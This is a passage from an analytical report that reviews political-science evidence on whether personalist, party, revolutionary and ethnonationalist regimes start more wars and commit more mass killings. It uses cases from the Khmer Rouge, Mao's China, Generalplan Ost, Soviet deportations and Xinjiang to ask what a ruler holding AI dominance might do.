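Part of the disagreement may come from how the two scholars sort regimes. Kim counts every party-based dictatorship as a machine, including hybrids in which one man dominates the party. Because the Geddes data give each regime a single label, Kim also counts Stalin's last years and Mao's China as machines, while Weeks counts them as unchecked rule. Kim gives Cambodia from 1975 to 2010 as an example of a purely party-based dictatorship, a period that includes the Khmer Rouge, who repeatedly attacked Vietnam.

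Kim repeated his tests with Weeks's own measure of personalism and still found no sign that military-led autocracies start more disputes than civilian-led ones. But that doesn't settle whether machines, the well-restrained civilian regimes, start as few disputes as democracies. When he counted the disputes each country started, regardless of target, the results gave Weeks some support. The difference between machines and democracies was small enough to be chance, while bosses started roughly 60 to 70 percent more disputes than democracies once he allowed for lasting differences between countries.

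There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Goldsmith, Semenovich and colleagues argue that political competition has more effect on whether a state starts conflicts than institutions that constrain the leader. A machine has such constraints, such as a politburo that can dismiss the leader, but no open competition. If competition is what keeps democracies from starting conflicts, those constraints are a poor substitute for an opposition that can replace the whole government.

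Conflict may also be a cause of personalist rule as well as a result of it. *The onset of civil armed conflicts and personalization of power in dictatorships* (2026) describes how the outbreak of a civil conflict can change what the elite want and are able to do, which lets the dictator gather power. The violence that produced a personalist regime may therefore explain some of its apparent belligerence. Such a ruler could still be dangerous, but restraining him would do less for peace than the raw comparison between regimes suggests.

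### Disputes, wars and missing regimes

A militarized dispute can be only a threat, and the initiator in the records is the state that made the first military move, even if it was trying to forestall an attack. Kim therefore repeated his analysis using disputes in which a state used force, using international crises, and treating the state that wanted to change the status quo as the initiator. His main conclusions stayed the same.

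Wars are too rare for an equally detailed comparison. Mukhametov's *The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule* classifies the initiators of 38 wars between 1946 and 2007, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Under the Geddes categories, his percentages work out to 12 wars started by democracies, 11 by party regimes, seven by personalist regimes, six by military regimes and two by monarchies. He concludes that military rule is not the most aggressive form of autocracy.

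These counts don't show which type is most dangerous, because they don't account for how many regimes of each type existed or how powerful they were. A type that governs more countries for longer will start more wars even if its governments are as cautious as those of other types. But party regimes did start 11 wars, so having a ruling party doesn't guarantee peace.

Frequency is also a poor measure of expected harm. A warning shot and a full invasion each count as one dispute, but a handful of events caused most of the deaths from mass violence since 1800. A type of regime that starts three times as many disputes could therefore cause much more or less than three times as many deaths. The tests also begin in 1946, so they leave out World War II, the worst war in history. The war in Europe fits Weeks's argument about unchecked rulers. Hitler took personal command of the German armed forces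 in February 1938. That August, General Ludwig Beck, the army's chief of staff, resigned after failing to unite his fellow generals against a war over Czechoslovakia.

Weeks's results do not cover monarchies and theocracies, two types that matter for AI dominance, because her four categories leave them out. About 30 percent of the years that countries spent under autocracy fall into her residual category, "other authoritarian", according to Kim.

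Kim did include monarchies and found them the least belligerent of all. He suggests this may be because royal families share power through councils, or because tradition helps hold the elite together. But his data end in 2000, before Saudi Arabia began its military campaign in Yemen in March 2015. That campaign started two months after King Salman came to the throne and made his son, Mohammed bin Salman, defence minister. Mohammed then gathered much of the power that senior princes had shared. The low rate for monarchies may therefore reflect royal families that govern together, and be a poor guide to how a king or crown prince who has sidelined his relatives would behave.

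Neither study has a separate category for theocracies, and there are too few of them for a statistical test. Iran's record also shows a limit of counting only who started each war. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, so such a count attributes the war to Saddam Hussein. It leaves out the decision Iran's leaders made in mid-1982, after recovering most of their territory, to carry the war into Iraq, which prolonged it until 1988.

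### Revolution and oil

States often fight their neighbours soon after a revolution. One explanation is that revolutions bring aggressive leaders to power, because people who risk their lives to overthrow a government tend to accept risks and want large changes. Colgan and Weeks (2014), in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, add that revolutions often destroy the institutions that could have restrained such leaders. They found that revolutions ending in personalist dictatorship were significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than those ending in other kinds of government.

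Lack of restraint accounts for part of the danger of revolutionary ideological regimes, since their likelihood of starting wars depends on whether a committee or a single man holds power after the revolution. Colgan and Weeks do not rule out that doctrine also contributes, because it may influence what the leader wants. A revolutionary leader whose colleagues can remove him may want to change the world as much as one without such colleagues, but he has to persuade them that the attempt is worth the risk.

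Oil can also weaken restraint. Colgan (2010) reports in *Oil and Revolutionary Governments* that oil-exporting states are involved in militarized disputes much more often than other states. He argues that the danger is greatest when a revolutionary government controls the oil. The revolution brings a risk-taking leader to power, and oil income lets him buy support at home, so he is less likely to lose office if a military venture fails. Muammar Gaddafi is a clear example. He took power in Libya in 1969, had ample oil money, and repeatedly sent troops into Chad. He lost there in 1987 but ruled for another 24 years.

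Oil also gives other states something to fight over, so part of the raw difference may not come from the character of the exporters. But oil's value as a prize does not easily explain the difference Colgan finds between revolutionary and other oil states. Saudi Arabia has long had far more oil than Libya, yet for decades it was much more cautious about sending its own army abroad.

### From Stalin to his successors

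Hidden differences can always confound comparisons between countries. The Soviet Union before and after 1953 allows a comparison within one country, because the official doctrine stayed the same while the leader became constrained.

Stalin approved Kim Il Sung's plan to attack South Korea in 1950, and armistice talks were still deadlocked when Stalin died in March 1953. Within weeks his successors decided to seek an end to the war, and the two sides signed an armistice that July. In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev secretly placed nuclear missiles in Cuba and brought the world close to nuclear war. No one had been able to dismiss Stalin, but Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and his recklessness over Cuba was among their complaints.

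The same restrained leadership also invaded Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979. In Hungary, the leaders first decided against using force, then reversed the decision a day later. Collective leadership ensured a discussion, but senior Communists agreed that losing an allied government was unacceptable. Stalin had been careful to avoid open war with the United States. His successors were not uniformly more peaceful, and the clearest improvement was that they could stop or remove a leader who took risks with a dangerous enemy.

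This fits Weeks's reasoning, in which insiders restrain a leader largely because a failed war would hurt them too. It also exposes a weakness in her reassuring result about machines. If insiders mainly oppose wars they might lose, AI dominance would give them less reason to oppose an attack, even if they kept their power to remove the leader, because almost no other country could fight back.

### Would the theory have predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine?

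Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a useful test of Weeks's theory because it happened long after she published it. Whether she would have predicted the invasion depends first on how an observer in 2021 would have classified Vladimir Putin's government.

How to classify Putin's Russia was disputed. A 2016 International Security Studies Forum roundtable on Weeks's book raised the possibility that the elite could restrain Russian aggression. On that reading, Russia was at least partly a machine, and the theory wrongly predicted restraint.

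By 2021 there was more reason to call Putin a boss. Constitutional amendments in 2020 had allowed him to remain president until 2036, and no party or committee had a realistic way to remove him. Because Putin gathered power gradually after 2000, a scale of personalism, such as the one Wright describes in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, would suit this case better than a single label.

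Russia's decision to invade Ukraine fits Weeks's description of an unchecked ruler. On 21 February 2022, three days before the invasion, Putin called on members of his Security Council one by one, on television, to support recognising two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent. When Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated, Putin rebuked him. Officials who fear public humiliation are unlikely to warn the ruler that his plan may fail. Putin seems to have expected a quick victory but did not get one, and two years later, after enormous losses, he was still president.

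Other parts of the theory fit Putin less well. Boris Yeltsin's circle chose him as successor in 1999. He did not gain power by eliminating rivals, so the argument that personalist regimes select unusually violent leaders explains little about his rise. His career in the security services also makes it unclear whether he counts as a civilian or something closer to a soldier.

Kim's work points to a rival explanation for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which is that the two countries share a long border and had been in conflict over territory since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Those facts alone would have made them one of the pairs of countries most likely to go to war, whoever governed Russia. The Soviet invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia also suggest that a more collective leadership might have used force to keep Ukraine from aligning with the West, though perhaps not on the same scale.

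Even with the right classification, Weeks's theory can't predict when a war will start, only that one is more likely. Suppose an observer in 2021 thought that a restrained Russian government had a 5 percent chance of invading in a given year. Tripling the odds because Putin was a boss would raise that to about 14 percent. The observer could have recognized his lack of restraint as a danger, but should still have expected peace that year.

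## Why do revolutionary ideological regimes kill so many of their own people?

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979, and about a fifth of the population died as a result. They also attacked Vietnam repeatedly, but most of the people they killed were Cambodians.

### The Khmer Rouge in power

Pol Pot and the other leaders of the Communist Party of Kampuchea wanted to turn Cambodia into a self-sufficient communist country within a few years. They abolished money, markets, private property and religious practice, and planned to pay for industry by exporting rice. Their 1976 plan called for three tonnes of rice per hectare, about three times the usual prewar yield.

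The Khmer Rouge began by emptying the cities. Phnom Penh, the capital, had taken in about two million refugees from the civil war, and soldiers marched everyone out, including hospital patients. Food was running short, but the demographer Heuveline thinks the motive was probably political (*The Demographic Analysis of Mortality Crises*). The party called the evacuees "new people" and trusted them less than the "base people", who already lived in the countryside.

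Both groups had to work on collective farms and eat in communal kitchens, so the party decided who ate. The government fed soldiers first and exported some of the food to pay for weapons. By 1976 civilians were already going hungry. Clinics had lost their trained staff and medicines. Many of the new people died of exhaustion, hunger or malaria, and officials could execute anyone for breaking a minor rule.

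The Khmer Rouge first killed officers and officials of the defeated government, and later members of their own party as well. At Tuol Sleng prison in Phnom Penh, interrogators tortured prisoners until they confessed to working for the CIA, the KGB or Vietnam and named accomplices for the security police to arrest. The prison took in more than 12,000 people, many of them Khmer Rouge members, and only a handful survived. *Genocidal Consolidation* (van der Maat, 2020) reports that by 1979 the leaders had purged over half of the party's highest-ranking members.

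The regime also attacked people because of their ethnicity or religion. It expelled most of the country's roughly 200,000 ethnic Vietnamese and killed nearly all who stayed. It banned the Cham, a Muslim minority, from practising Islam, broke up their villages and killed many thousands of them. In 2018 a UN-backed tribunal in Phnom Penh ruled that the regime had committed genocide against both groups.

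Khmer Rouge raids into Vietnam became deadlier in 1977, and Vietnam responded that December with a short invasion. The raids continued, and in April 1978 Cambodian troops killed about 3,000 villagers at Ba Chuc, near the border. Pol Pot suspected his own forces in eastern Cambodia of siding with Vietnam, and his purge of that region destroyed part of his army and killed perhaps 100,000 people or more. Vietnam, which was much stronger, invaded again at the end of 1978 and took Phnom Penh in two weeks.

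### Deaths from violence and from hunger

Pol Pot put the number of deaths at 800,000, according to Country Studies' *Revolutionary Terror*. The government that Vietnam installed after him claimed more than three million, but it had counted many victims more than once. The most careful estimate is by Heuveline (2015), in *The boundaries of genocide*. He projected the population forward from the 1962 census to April 1975, and backward from the 1998 census to January 1979. After allowing for births, migration and the deaths expected in normal conditions, he took the remaining gap between the two totals as the number of *excess deaths*. Much of the data is uncertain, so he gave 47 quantities a range of plausible values and repeated the calculation with 10,000 random combinations.

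The middle result was 1.9 million excess deaths, with a 95 percent interval of 1.2 million to 2.76 million. That is 21 percent of everyone who lived under the regime, including children born during it, with a 90 percent interval of about 15 to 28 percent. The Cambodia Daily's *Expert Has New Numbers on Deaths Under KR* reported that a demographer hired by the tribunal reached a similar range, 1.75 to 2.2 million deaths.

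Heuveline attributes about 1.09 million of the deaths to violence (95 percent interval 0.73 to 1.46 million), which leaves roughly 800,000 from hunger, disease and exhaustion. He inferred this split from the age and sex of the dead. Hunger and disease usually kill young children and old people first, so an unusually high number of deaths among young men suggests violence. The method can't separate executions from deaths in combat. Most earlier analysts thought executions accounted for a third to a half of the excess deaths.

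Stephen Heder, who collected about 1,000 testimonies in 1980 and 1981, estimated that about half of the ethnic Chinese new people, a third of the Khmer new people, and a quarter of the Khmer base people died. The base people were the peasants in whose name the party ruled, so hatred of its declared enemies can't be the whole explanation.

### How a doctrine leads to a purge

A sequence of four steps can account for both the executions and the hunger:

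1. The leaders hold a doctrine on which some groups stand in the way of a perfect society. For the Khmer Rouge these included city people, landowners and the Vietnamese.
2. They begin a programme that needs everyone's participation, so the party takes control of food, work and movement. Families lose the private stores and side jobs that would have helped them through a bad year.
3. The programme falls short of its targets. The leaders are certain that the doctrine is right, so they conclude that someone is sabotaging it.
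4. They purge the suspected saboteurs, who include officials who reported the problems. The remaining officials learn to report success, and the leaders continue with even less idea of what is happening.

*Democidal Thinking* (Saucier and Akers, 2018) proposes that the rhetoric of every perpetrator of mass killing contains a common set of oversimplified beliefs, all of which blame an out-group. That would explain the first step, but many movements blame an out-group without killing it. The later steps explain why the killing grows. Cambodian officials who were short of their rice quotas often cut the workers' rations to deliver the rice anyway, because admitting a shortfall could lead to arrest. At Tuol Sleng, each forced confession produced more names, which seemed to prove that the conspiracy was even larger than the leaders had feared.

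Nuon Chea, Pol Pot's deputy, still believed in the conspiracy decades later. He told an interviewer that "we failed because the enemy's spies attacked and sabotaged us from the start".

### The Great Leap Forward

The same steps led to a much larger famine in China, where executions made up a far smaller share of the deaths. In 1957 the Communist Party labelled more than half a million people "rightists", many of them for criticising it. The next year Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to catch up with the industrial powers in a few years. The party merged almost all peasant households into about 26,000 communes with shared kitchens. It also took millions of people from the fields to make steel in small furnaces, and much of the steel was useless.

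Local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, when the real figure was about 200 million, and based its demands for grain on the inflated figure. When deliveries fell short, Mao accepted reports that peasants were hiding grain. Officials searched homes and beat people, some to death, to find food that often did not exist.

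In the summer of 1959, China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter about the failures of the Great Leap Forward. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against "right opportunists", in which the party punished millions of members and officials. The state kept exporting grain as the famine worsened. About 30 million people died, although estimates range from 15 to 45 million.

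Mao did not plan the famine and had nothing to gain from it. The false harvest figures and useless steel of 1958 were mainly blunders, though his earlier persecution of critics had made such blunders likely. The fatal beatings were intentional. Most of the deaths came after Peng's letter and are harder to classify. By then one of his most senior colleagues had clearly warned Mao, who punished him and kept taking grain from starving villages. Mao was reckless because he accepted a grave risk to millions of people to protect his programme and his authority. Pol Pot was reckless in the same way when he exported rice from a hungry country.

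China's leaders eventually changed course. From late 1960 they let families farm small plots again, and they began importing grain. Mao had removed Peng, but enough experienced leaders remained to repair some of the damage, whereas in Cambodia many of the people who might have done this were dead. At a party conference in 1962, Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, quoted peasants who blamed human error for 70 percent of the disaster. Mao did not forgive him, and Liu died in custody in 1969 during the Cultural Revolution.

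### Does ideology predict mass killing?

Two famous cases can't show that ideology makes mass killing more likely in general. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, Harff (2003) studied 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. She compared the 35 in which governments or their rivals went on to commit genocide or politicide with the 91 in which they didn't. One of her six risk factors was an *exclusionary ideology*, a belief system with an overriding purpose that justifies persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people.

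In Harff's model of countries in crisis, an exclusionary ideology multiplies the odds of genocide or politicide by about 2.6, though this estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Autocracy multiplies the odds by 3.5. A country in crisis with none of the model's six risk factors has a 2.8 percent chance of genocide or politicide. An exclusionary ideology alone raises this to 6.9 percent, and adding autocracy raises it to about 20 percent.

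Her definition of exclusionary ideology is broad. Besides strict Marxism-Leninism, it covers apartheid in South Africa, Islamic law in Saudi Arabia, rigid anticommunism in Taiwan and strict secular nationalism in Turkey. East Germany counts as exclusionary throughout its history, although it never committed mass killing.

The model correctly identified 26 of the 35 cases, but it also flagged 25 crises that did not lead to genocide or politicide. These results are for the same events that Harff used to build it. *New Lessons Learned?* (Hazlett 2011) reassessed the model with more than ten years of new data and found that it gave no usable forecast without adjustments. Hazlett specifically questioned two risk factors, previous genocide and rule by an ethnic minority, so his criticism is less damaging to the finding about ideology.

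Kim (2016), in *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing*, examined whether leaders who come to power through revolution are especially likely to begin genocide or politicide. He counted someone as a revolutionary leader only if he took power irregularly and then radically changed society. Stalin qualifies, but Khrushchev was too junior in 1917 to count. In Kim's data on 162 countries from 1955 to 2004, revolutionary leaders governed in 13 percent of the country-years but began 18 of the 41 mass killings.

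Kim estimates that the chance of a mass killing beginning in a given year was 1.3 percent under a revolutionary leader and 0.3 percent under other leaders, after controlling for war, income, political instability and the level of democracy. If those rates stayed constant for 20 years, the chance of at least one mass killing would be about 23 percent under revolutionary leaders and 6 percent under the others. Mass killings were not significantly more likely to begin under leaders who had seized power without a revolution, for example in a coup, than under leaders who took office by regular means.

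Ideology made a large difference among the revolutionaries. The odds of mass killing were about 7.5 times as high under those with an exclusionary ideology as under leaders who took office by regular means. For revolutionaries without such an ideology, the odds were 1.8 times as high, a difference that chance could explain. The higher risk under revolutionary leaders remained when Kim added constraints on the leader and the Geddes regime categories to his model.

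Limits on executive power still matter. Gates and Aydin (2008), in *From Repression to Genocide*, report that such limits are particularly effective at reducing mass killing, while mass political participation alone makes it more likely. Colgan and Weeks argue, in explaining war, that revolutions often destroy these limits, and this may help explain mass killing too.

All these results depend on which killings researchers count, as Wayman and Tago showed in *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949–87* (2009) by comparing the two main data sets. Harff's list, which Kim also used in an updated version, omits the Great Leap famine because it includes only policies that aim to destroy a group. Its two Chinese entries, for 1959 and for the Cultural Revolution, total less than a million deaths, while the famine killed about 30 million people.

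Like counts of militarized disputes, the tests also don't account for the size of each case. The Khmer Rouge's killings count as one case, and so do those in Iran after 1981, where Harff estimates 10,000 to 20,000 deaths.

### War, rivalry and the leader's character

War is the most obvious alternative explanation. Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay (2004), in *Draining the Sea*, studied 147 wars from 1945 to 2000 and found that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars. Guerrillas depend on civilians for food and shelter and are hard to defeat directly, so governments attack the civilians instead. Mass killing was much more likely when guerrillas had strong local support or seriously threatened the regime. Guerrilla war explains killings by governments with quite different doctrines, including Guatemala's anticommunist military.

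Perkoski and Chenoweth (2017) found a similar effect of threat in popular uprisings. Mass killings of at least 1,000 civilians occurred in just under half of the uprisings they studied, but the odds were lower when the resistance was nonviolent. They think this is because nonviolent movements are less of a physical threat to the people in power.

Cambodia's brutal war, including heavy American bombing, may have made the Khmer Rouge more violent, but they did most of their killing after they had won. Mao faced no guerrillas during the Great Leap Forward. Kim found that civil conflict raised the annual chance of mass killing from 0.3 to 1.7 percent, slightly more than having a revolutionary leader did. But mass killing was more likely under revolutionary leaders than under other leaders, whether or not there was a war. In Harff's data, nearly every genocide or politicide began during or soon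 after an upheaval, but most upheavals led to neither.

Van der Maat argues that leaders often kill civilians to defeat rivals inside their own regime. A leader who can't safely arrest a powerful rival may start a campaign against some other group. The campaign lets him build militias his rival doesn't control and forces local officials to either help or reveal their opposition. Once the rival has lost his supporters, the leader can purge him. Pol Pot took so much rice from the Northwest zone, his rivals' base, that people starved. He later purged the zone's leaders.

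This theory explains the timing of the killing better than ideology does. A committed believer who also wanted to survive would normally secure his own position before starting anything as risky as mass murder. Van der Maat also notes that scholars may judge a communist leader less radical because he killed fewer people, which would make the evidence that ideology causes killing partly circular.

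But rivalry does not explain why the Khmer Rouge abolished money or emptied the cities in their first days in power. It also fits poorly with Kim's finding that revolutionary leaders remain dangerous long after they consolidate power. In the raw data, the risk was highest just after a revolution, then fell, and rose sharply again once the leader had been in office for six years. Rivalry probably influenced when the Khmer Rouge killed and which party members they purged, but their doctrine better explains why they tried to remake the whole country. If AI dominance made a ruler safe from rivals, his doctrine could still give him a reason to kill.

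The leader's character is harder to separate from doctrine. Kim agrees that revolutions bring risk-takers to power and adds that these leaders can learn from winning that violence works. He acknowledges that he can't tell from his data how much of the effect comes from these traits, from ideology or from the disciplined organisations that revolutionaries build.

China after Mao suggests that an official doctrine is not enough to cause mass killing. Harff classifies the country's ideology as exclusionary through 1998, but she lists no mass killing there under Mao's successors, who kept the doctrine but lost interest in most of its programme. Still, Pol Pot's personality alone can't explain Cambodia, because colleagues such as Nuon Chea shared his aims and helped carry them out.

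### Why Cuba was different

Revolutionary Cuba is not on Harff's list, although it had many of the conditions that should make mass killing likely. Fidel Castro won power in a guerrilla war in 1959, adopted Marxism-Leninism, nationalised most of the economy and built a loyal army. He had good reason to fear enemies, since the United States organised an invasion by Cuban exiles in 1961 and rebels fought in the Escambray mountains until the mid-1960s. The government executed hundreds of people in its first year and probably thousands in all, and it held tens of thousands in labour camps, but nothing it did approached the scale of the killing in Cambodia.

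Castro's government moved many families out of the Escambray mountains to deprive the rebels there of support. This was harsh, but it served the same military purpose as a massacre would have. Hundreds of thousands of Cubans who opposed the revolution or had lost their property left for the United States, often with the government's consent. The Khmer Rouge kept people like these inside Cambodia and treated them as a permanent threat.

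Cuba also had a great economic failure. Castro mobilised much of the country to produce ten million tonnes of sugar in 1970, but the harvest came to about 8.5 million and the effort badly damaged the rest of the economy. That July he told a huge crowd that the leadership was to blame, himself included. He could be candid because nobody was in a position to remove him, and Soviet aid helped keep the failure from becoming a famine. But Mao was also secure in 1959, and he chose to punish Peng.

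Cuba was one of many exceptions. At least 67 of the 85 revolutionary leaders in Kim's data began no genocide or politicide between 1955 and 2004. Harff's model rated Mozambique as high-risk in 1976, soon after a Marxist liberation movement took power, but no genocide or politicide followed. Knowing that a regime is revolutionary should still greatly raise an observer's estimate of the danger, but most such regimes will not become another Khmer Rouge. A better warning sign is a leadership that forces the whole population into an untested programme, prevents people from leaving and arrests officials who report that the programme is failing.

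## What happens to foreign peoples under ethnonationalist and universalist rulers?

Most of the people who died under Pol Pot and Mao belonged to the same nation as their rulers. But a ruler with AI dominance would have power over the whole world, so nearly everyone he ruled would be a foreigner. It would then matter a great deal whether his doctrine allowed foreigners to join his people or excluded them by birth.

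### How many people would be outsiders?

The table shows how many of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive in 2026 would be outsiders if an ethnonationalist from China, Russia or Iran ruled the world. The sizes of the three peoples are rounded and include members living abroad. The Persian figure is the least certain.

| Favoured people | Members | Outsiders in the home country | Outsiders worldwide | Outsiders per member |
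|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han Chinese | 1.35 billion | 9% | 84% | 5 |
| Russians | 130 million | About 20% | 98% | 63 |
| Persians | 55 million | 40–50% | 99% | 150 |

None of the three governments is openly ethnonationalist today. China and Russia describe themselves as multiethnic states, and Iran's leaders claim to act for Islam. The table shows what would be at stake if a ruler of one of them adopted ethnonationalism.

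Suppose members of the favoured people have lives of average value *a*, outsiders have lives of average value *b*, and *s* is the members' share of the population. The average over everyone is *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*. If *a* is 1 and *b* is −1, a Han ethnonationalist who ruled only China, where *s* is 0.91, would produce an average of 0.82. If he ruled the world, where *s* is 0.16, and treated each group as he had in China, the average would be −0.68. How well an autocracy's typical subject lives today is therefore weak evidence of how good its AI dominance would be, unless the regime would treat foreigners much as it treats its own majority.

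### Can an outsider become a full member?

Universalist doctrines differ from ethnonationalist ones in letting outsiders become full members by doing something open to anyone, such as professing a creed, learning a language or serving the state. Ethnonationalist doctrines base membership on ancestry, which nobody can change.

An ethnonationalist ruler who conquers a people has no reason to convert them. He can deny them citizenship and use them as labour. If he wants their land for his own people, he can expel them, and if expulsion is too slow or there is nowhere to send them, he may kill them. Most such rulers stop well short of killing. The Gulf monarchies, for example, almost never give citizenship to their migrant workers but want them alive and working. In 1923, after Greece's failed invasion of Turkey, the two countries agreed to exchange most of their remaining minorities by force.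 The exchange was brutal but left most of those people alive in another state, whereas a ruler of the whole world would have no other state to send people to.

A universalist ruler wants to convert foreign peoples. He takes over the schools, bans rival creeds and promotes those who comply. Stalin, a Georgian, could rise to rule the Soviet Union because its doctrine didn't reserve power for Russians. People who refuse to convert face prison or death. They can escape this by converting, but they may lose their religion or language, and their children may grow up knowing neither.

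Universalist rulers may still be more dangerous to some foreign peoples. A ruler who intends to save or liberate all humanity has a reason to interfere with everyone, including distant peoples whom an ethnonationalist might ignore because he doesn't want their land.

Classifying a regime requires looking at what it does as well as what it proclaims, because a regime with a universalist doctrine can still distrust people for their ancestry. North Korea ranks families partly by what their grandfathers did before and during the Korean War, and the Khmer Rouge killed ethnic Vietnamese while professing a doctrine based on class. How officials treat a convert's children is often the best evidence. If they still treat the children as outsiders, the regime judges people by descent, even if its doctrine is universalist.

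### Generalplan Ost

Nazi Germany left the most detailed record of what an ethnonationalist regime intended to do with conquered foreigners. Generalplan Ost ("General Plan East") was a series of plans for resettling eastern Europe with Germans. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, commissioned five versions between 1940 and 1943, according to *Wissenschaft, Planung, Vertreibung* by Heinemann, Oberkrome and colleagues.

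The Nazis' Generalplan Ost covered Poland, the Baltic states, Belarus and parts of Ukraine and Russia. According to Yad Vashem's *Generalplan Ost*, about 45 million people lived there, including five to six million Jews. In a version from November 1941, the SS security office planned to deport or murder 31 million people and keep 14 million as slave labourers. The planners assumed that the Jews would be murdered. For other peoples, the share to be removed depended on the planners' view of their racial worth. They planned to remove 80 to 85 percent of Poles, for instance, but about half of Czechs.

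In June 1942 Konrad Meyer, an agricultural scientist who led the planning for Himmler, proposed moving the inhabitants to other land within the conquered territories instead of deporting them. This sounded milder, but he also planned to empty cities and set up enormous forced-labour projects, and Heinemann and colleagues conclude that much of the population would have been murdered or starved. Meyer wanted to settle about five million Germans, while Yad Vashem gives a figure of ten million for the whole scheme.

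The Nazis accepted some Poles as Germans, but only those they supposed had German ancestry. Poles could not assimilate through learning or belief alone. By 1944 the Nazis had put 2.8 million people in Poland on a list that graded their suitability to become German. SS examiners inspected people's noses, cheekbones, skin and hair. When someone of foreign origin passed, the examiners attributed this to German ancestry that his family had forgotten.

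Germany carried out only part of the programme during the war. Heinemann and colleagues report that in occupied Poland it settled more than 700,000 Germans, drove about 800,000 non-Jewish Poles from their homes, took 1.7 million people to Germany as forced labourers and abducted 20,000 to 50,000 children to raise as Germans. It also murdered three million Polish Jews, about nine in ten.

The expulsions lagged far behind the plans. Tooze, in *Chartbook 453*, cites an early target of 4.4 million deportations from German-annexed Poland, including one million Jews. By the end of 1940 the SS had displaced 305,000 people, 7 percent of the target, because moving people faster would have caused chaos. Yad Vashem writes that the Nazis lost interest in the plan after their defeat at Stalingrad, while Heinemann and colleagues find that the planners kept working even when defeat was foreseeable. Either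 way, a shortage of transport and the Soviet army stopped the plan, and nothing suggests that the planners had second thoughts. A ruler with AI dominance might face neither a transport shortage nor an army strong enough to stop the expulsions.

Hitler's regime is an extreme case even among ethnonationalists, most of whom have never planned to remove the population of half a continent. It is therefore better evidence of the worst that ethnonationalist rulers can do to foreign peoples than of what they usually do.

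### How a universalist state came to deport whole peoples

*The Origins of Soviet Ethnic Cleansing* (Martin 1998) describes how the early Soviet Union, by contrast, gave each nation, however small, its own territory, schools and elite. The state also created written languages for dozens of groups that had none, and even discouraged voluntary assimilation. The Bolsheviks wanted everyone to become a communist, and thought people would accept communism more readily in their own language.

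Yet between 1935 and 1938 the same government deported people from at least nine nationalities, including Poles, Germans, Finns, Koreans and Kurds. In the autumn of 1937 it sent about 170,000 Koreans from the Pacific coast to Central Asia, fearing they would help Japan in a war. In 1937 and 1938 the secret police shot about 247,000 people in operations that mainly targeted Poles, Germans, Latvians and other nationalities with ties abroad.

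Martin argues that the two policies had a common origin. The government had organised the country by nationality and hoped that well-treated minorities would attract their relatives across the border to communism. Once Stalin began to worry more about foreign influence, he saw those ties as a threat. The state already had a means of identifying minorities, because Soviet identity papers had recorded each person's nationality since 1932. In 1938 the secret police ordered officials to record nationality by descent, using the parents' nationality instead of the holder's own statement.

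The wartime deportations went further and removed entire peoples. In November 1943 the secret police deported the Karachays, a people of almost 70,000 in the North Caucasus, including 2,500 who were serving in the Red Army (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Exile and the empire*, 2024). In February 1944 they deported around 500,000 Chechens and Ingush in little more than a week, and in May they deported 183,000 Crimean Tatars in two days. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, notes that the operations diverted some 20,000 secret police troops and many trains from the war against Germany.

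The official charge was collaboration with the Germans, but the police didn't look for individual collaborators. All ethnic Ingush were to be deported, including children. Communist Crimes, an Estonian history project, lists only exceptions based on marriage, such as for Ingush women with husbands of another nationality. Party members and decorated soldiers were deported too. By the membership test, the Soviet Union was treating these peoples as an ethnonationalist state would, since nothing a Chechen had done could exempt him. Nearly a quarter of the people deported from the North Caucasus had died by 1948, mostly from hunger, cold and disease.

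The deportations still differed greatly from Generalplan Ost. Stalin's government punished these peoples for supposed disloyalty, but it did not plan to exterminate them or regard them as biologically inferior. Most other Soviet minorities kept their schools and territories. After Stalin's death, Nikita Khrushchev could condemn the deportations as a violation of the party's own principles. In 1957 his government restored the territories of the Chechens, Ingush and Karachays, although it didn't let the Crimean Tatars go home. A Nazi successor who wanted to readmit the victims would have had to give up the regime's central belief. Soviet doctrine had not prevented the crime, but it gave a later leader grounds for correcting it. That correction depended on Stalin dying, and lock-in could remove the chance of a similar one.

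### Xinjiang since 2017

The Chinese government's campaign in Xinjiang, in China's far west, is a recent case of forced assimilation. About 11.6 million Uyghurs live there, most of them Muslims who speak a Turkic language. The government expanded surveillance after several deadly attacks by Uyghur militants, including one that killed 31 people at Kunming railway station in 2014. In 2017 the government began detaining large numbers of people without trial.

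Detainees studied Mandarin, Chinese law and party doctrine, and had to renounce "extremist" ideas. A leaked list from one county shows that officials detained people for praying regularly, wearing a veil, applying for a passport or having too many children. Nobody outside the government knows how many people it held. In 2018 a UN committee cited estimates ranging from tens of thousands to more than a million. Human Rights Watch found in official statistics that prosecutors also charged about 540,000 people in the region between 2017 and 2021.

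The birth rate in Xinjiang fell from 15.9 per thousand people in 2017 to 8.1 in 2019. In 2018 doctors there performed 243 sterilisations per 100,000 people, compared with 32 in China as a whole. The UN human rights office, which reported these figures in August 2022, found credible evidence of torture and coercive birth control. It concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. The US government has called the campaign genocide, but the UN office did not use that term.

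China rejects all of this. It describes the camps as vocational training centres that prevented terrorism, and announced in December 2019 that all the trainees had "graduated". It attributes the fall in births to later marriage and to applying the same family-planning limits to everyone, after decades in which minorities could have more children than Han. It also notes that the Uyghur population grew by 16 percent between 2010 and 2020. But most of that growth came before the campaign began, and equal limits don't explain the evidence of coercion.

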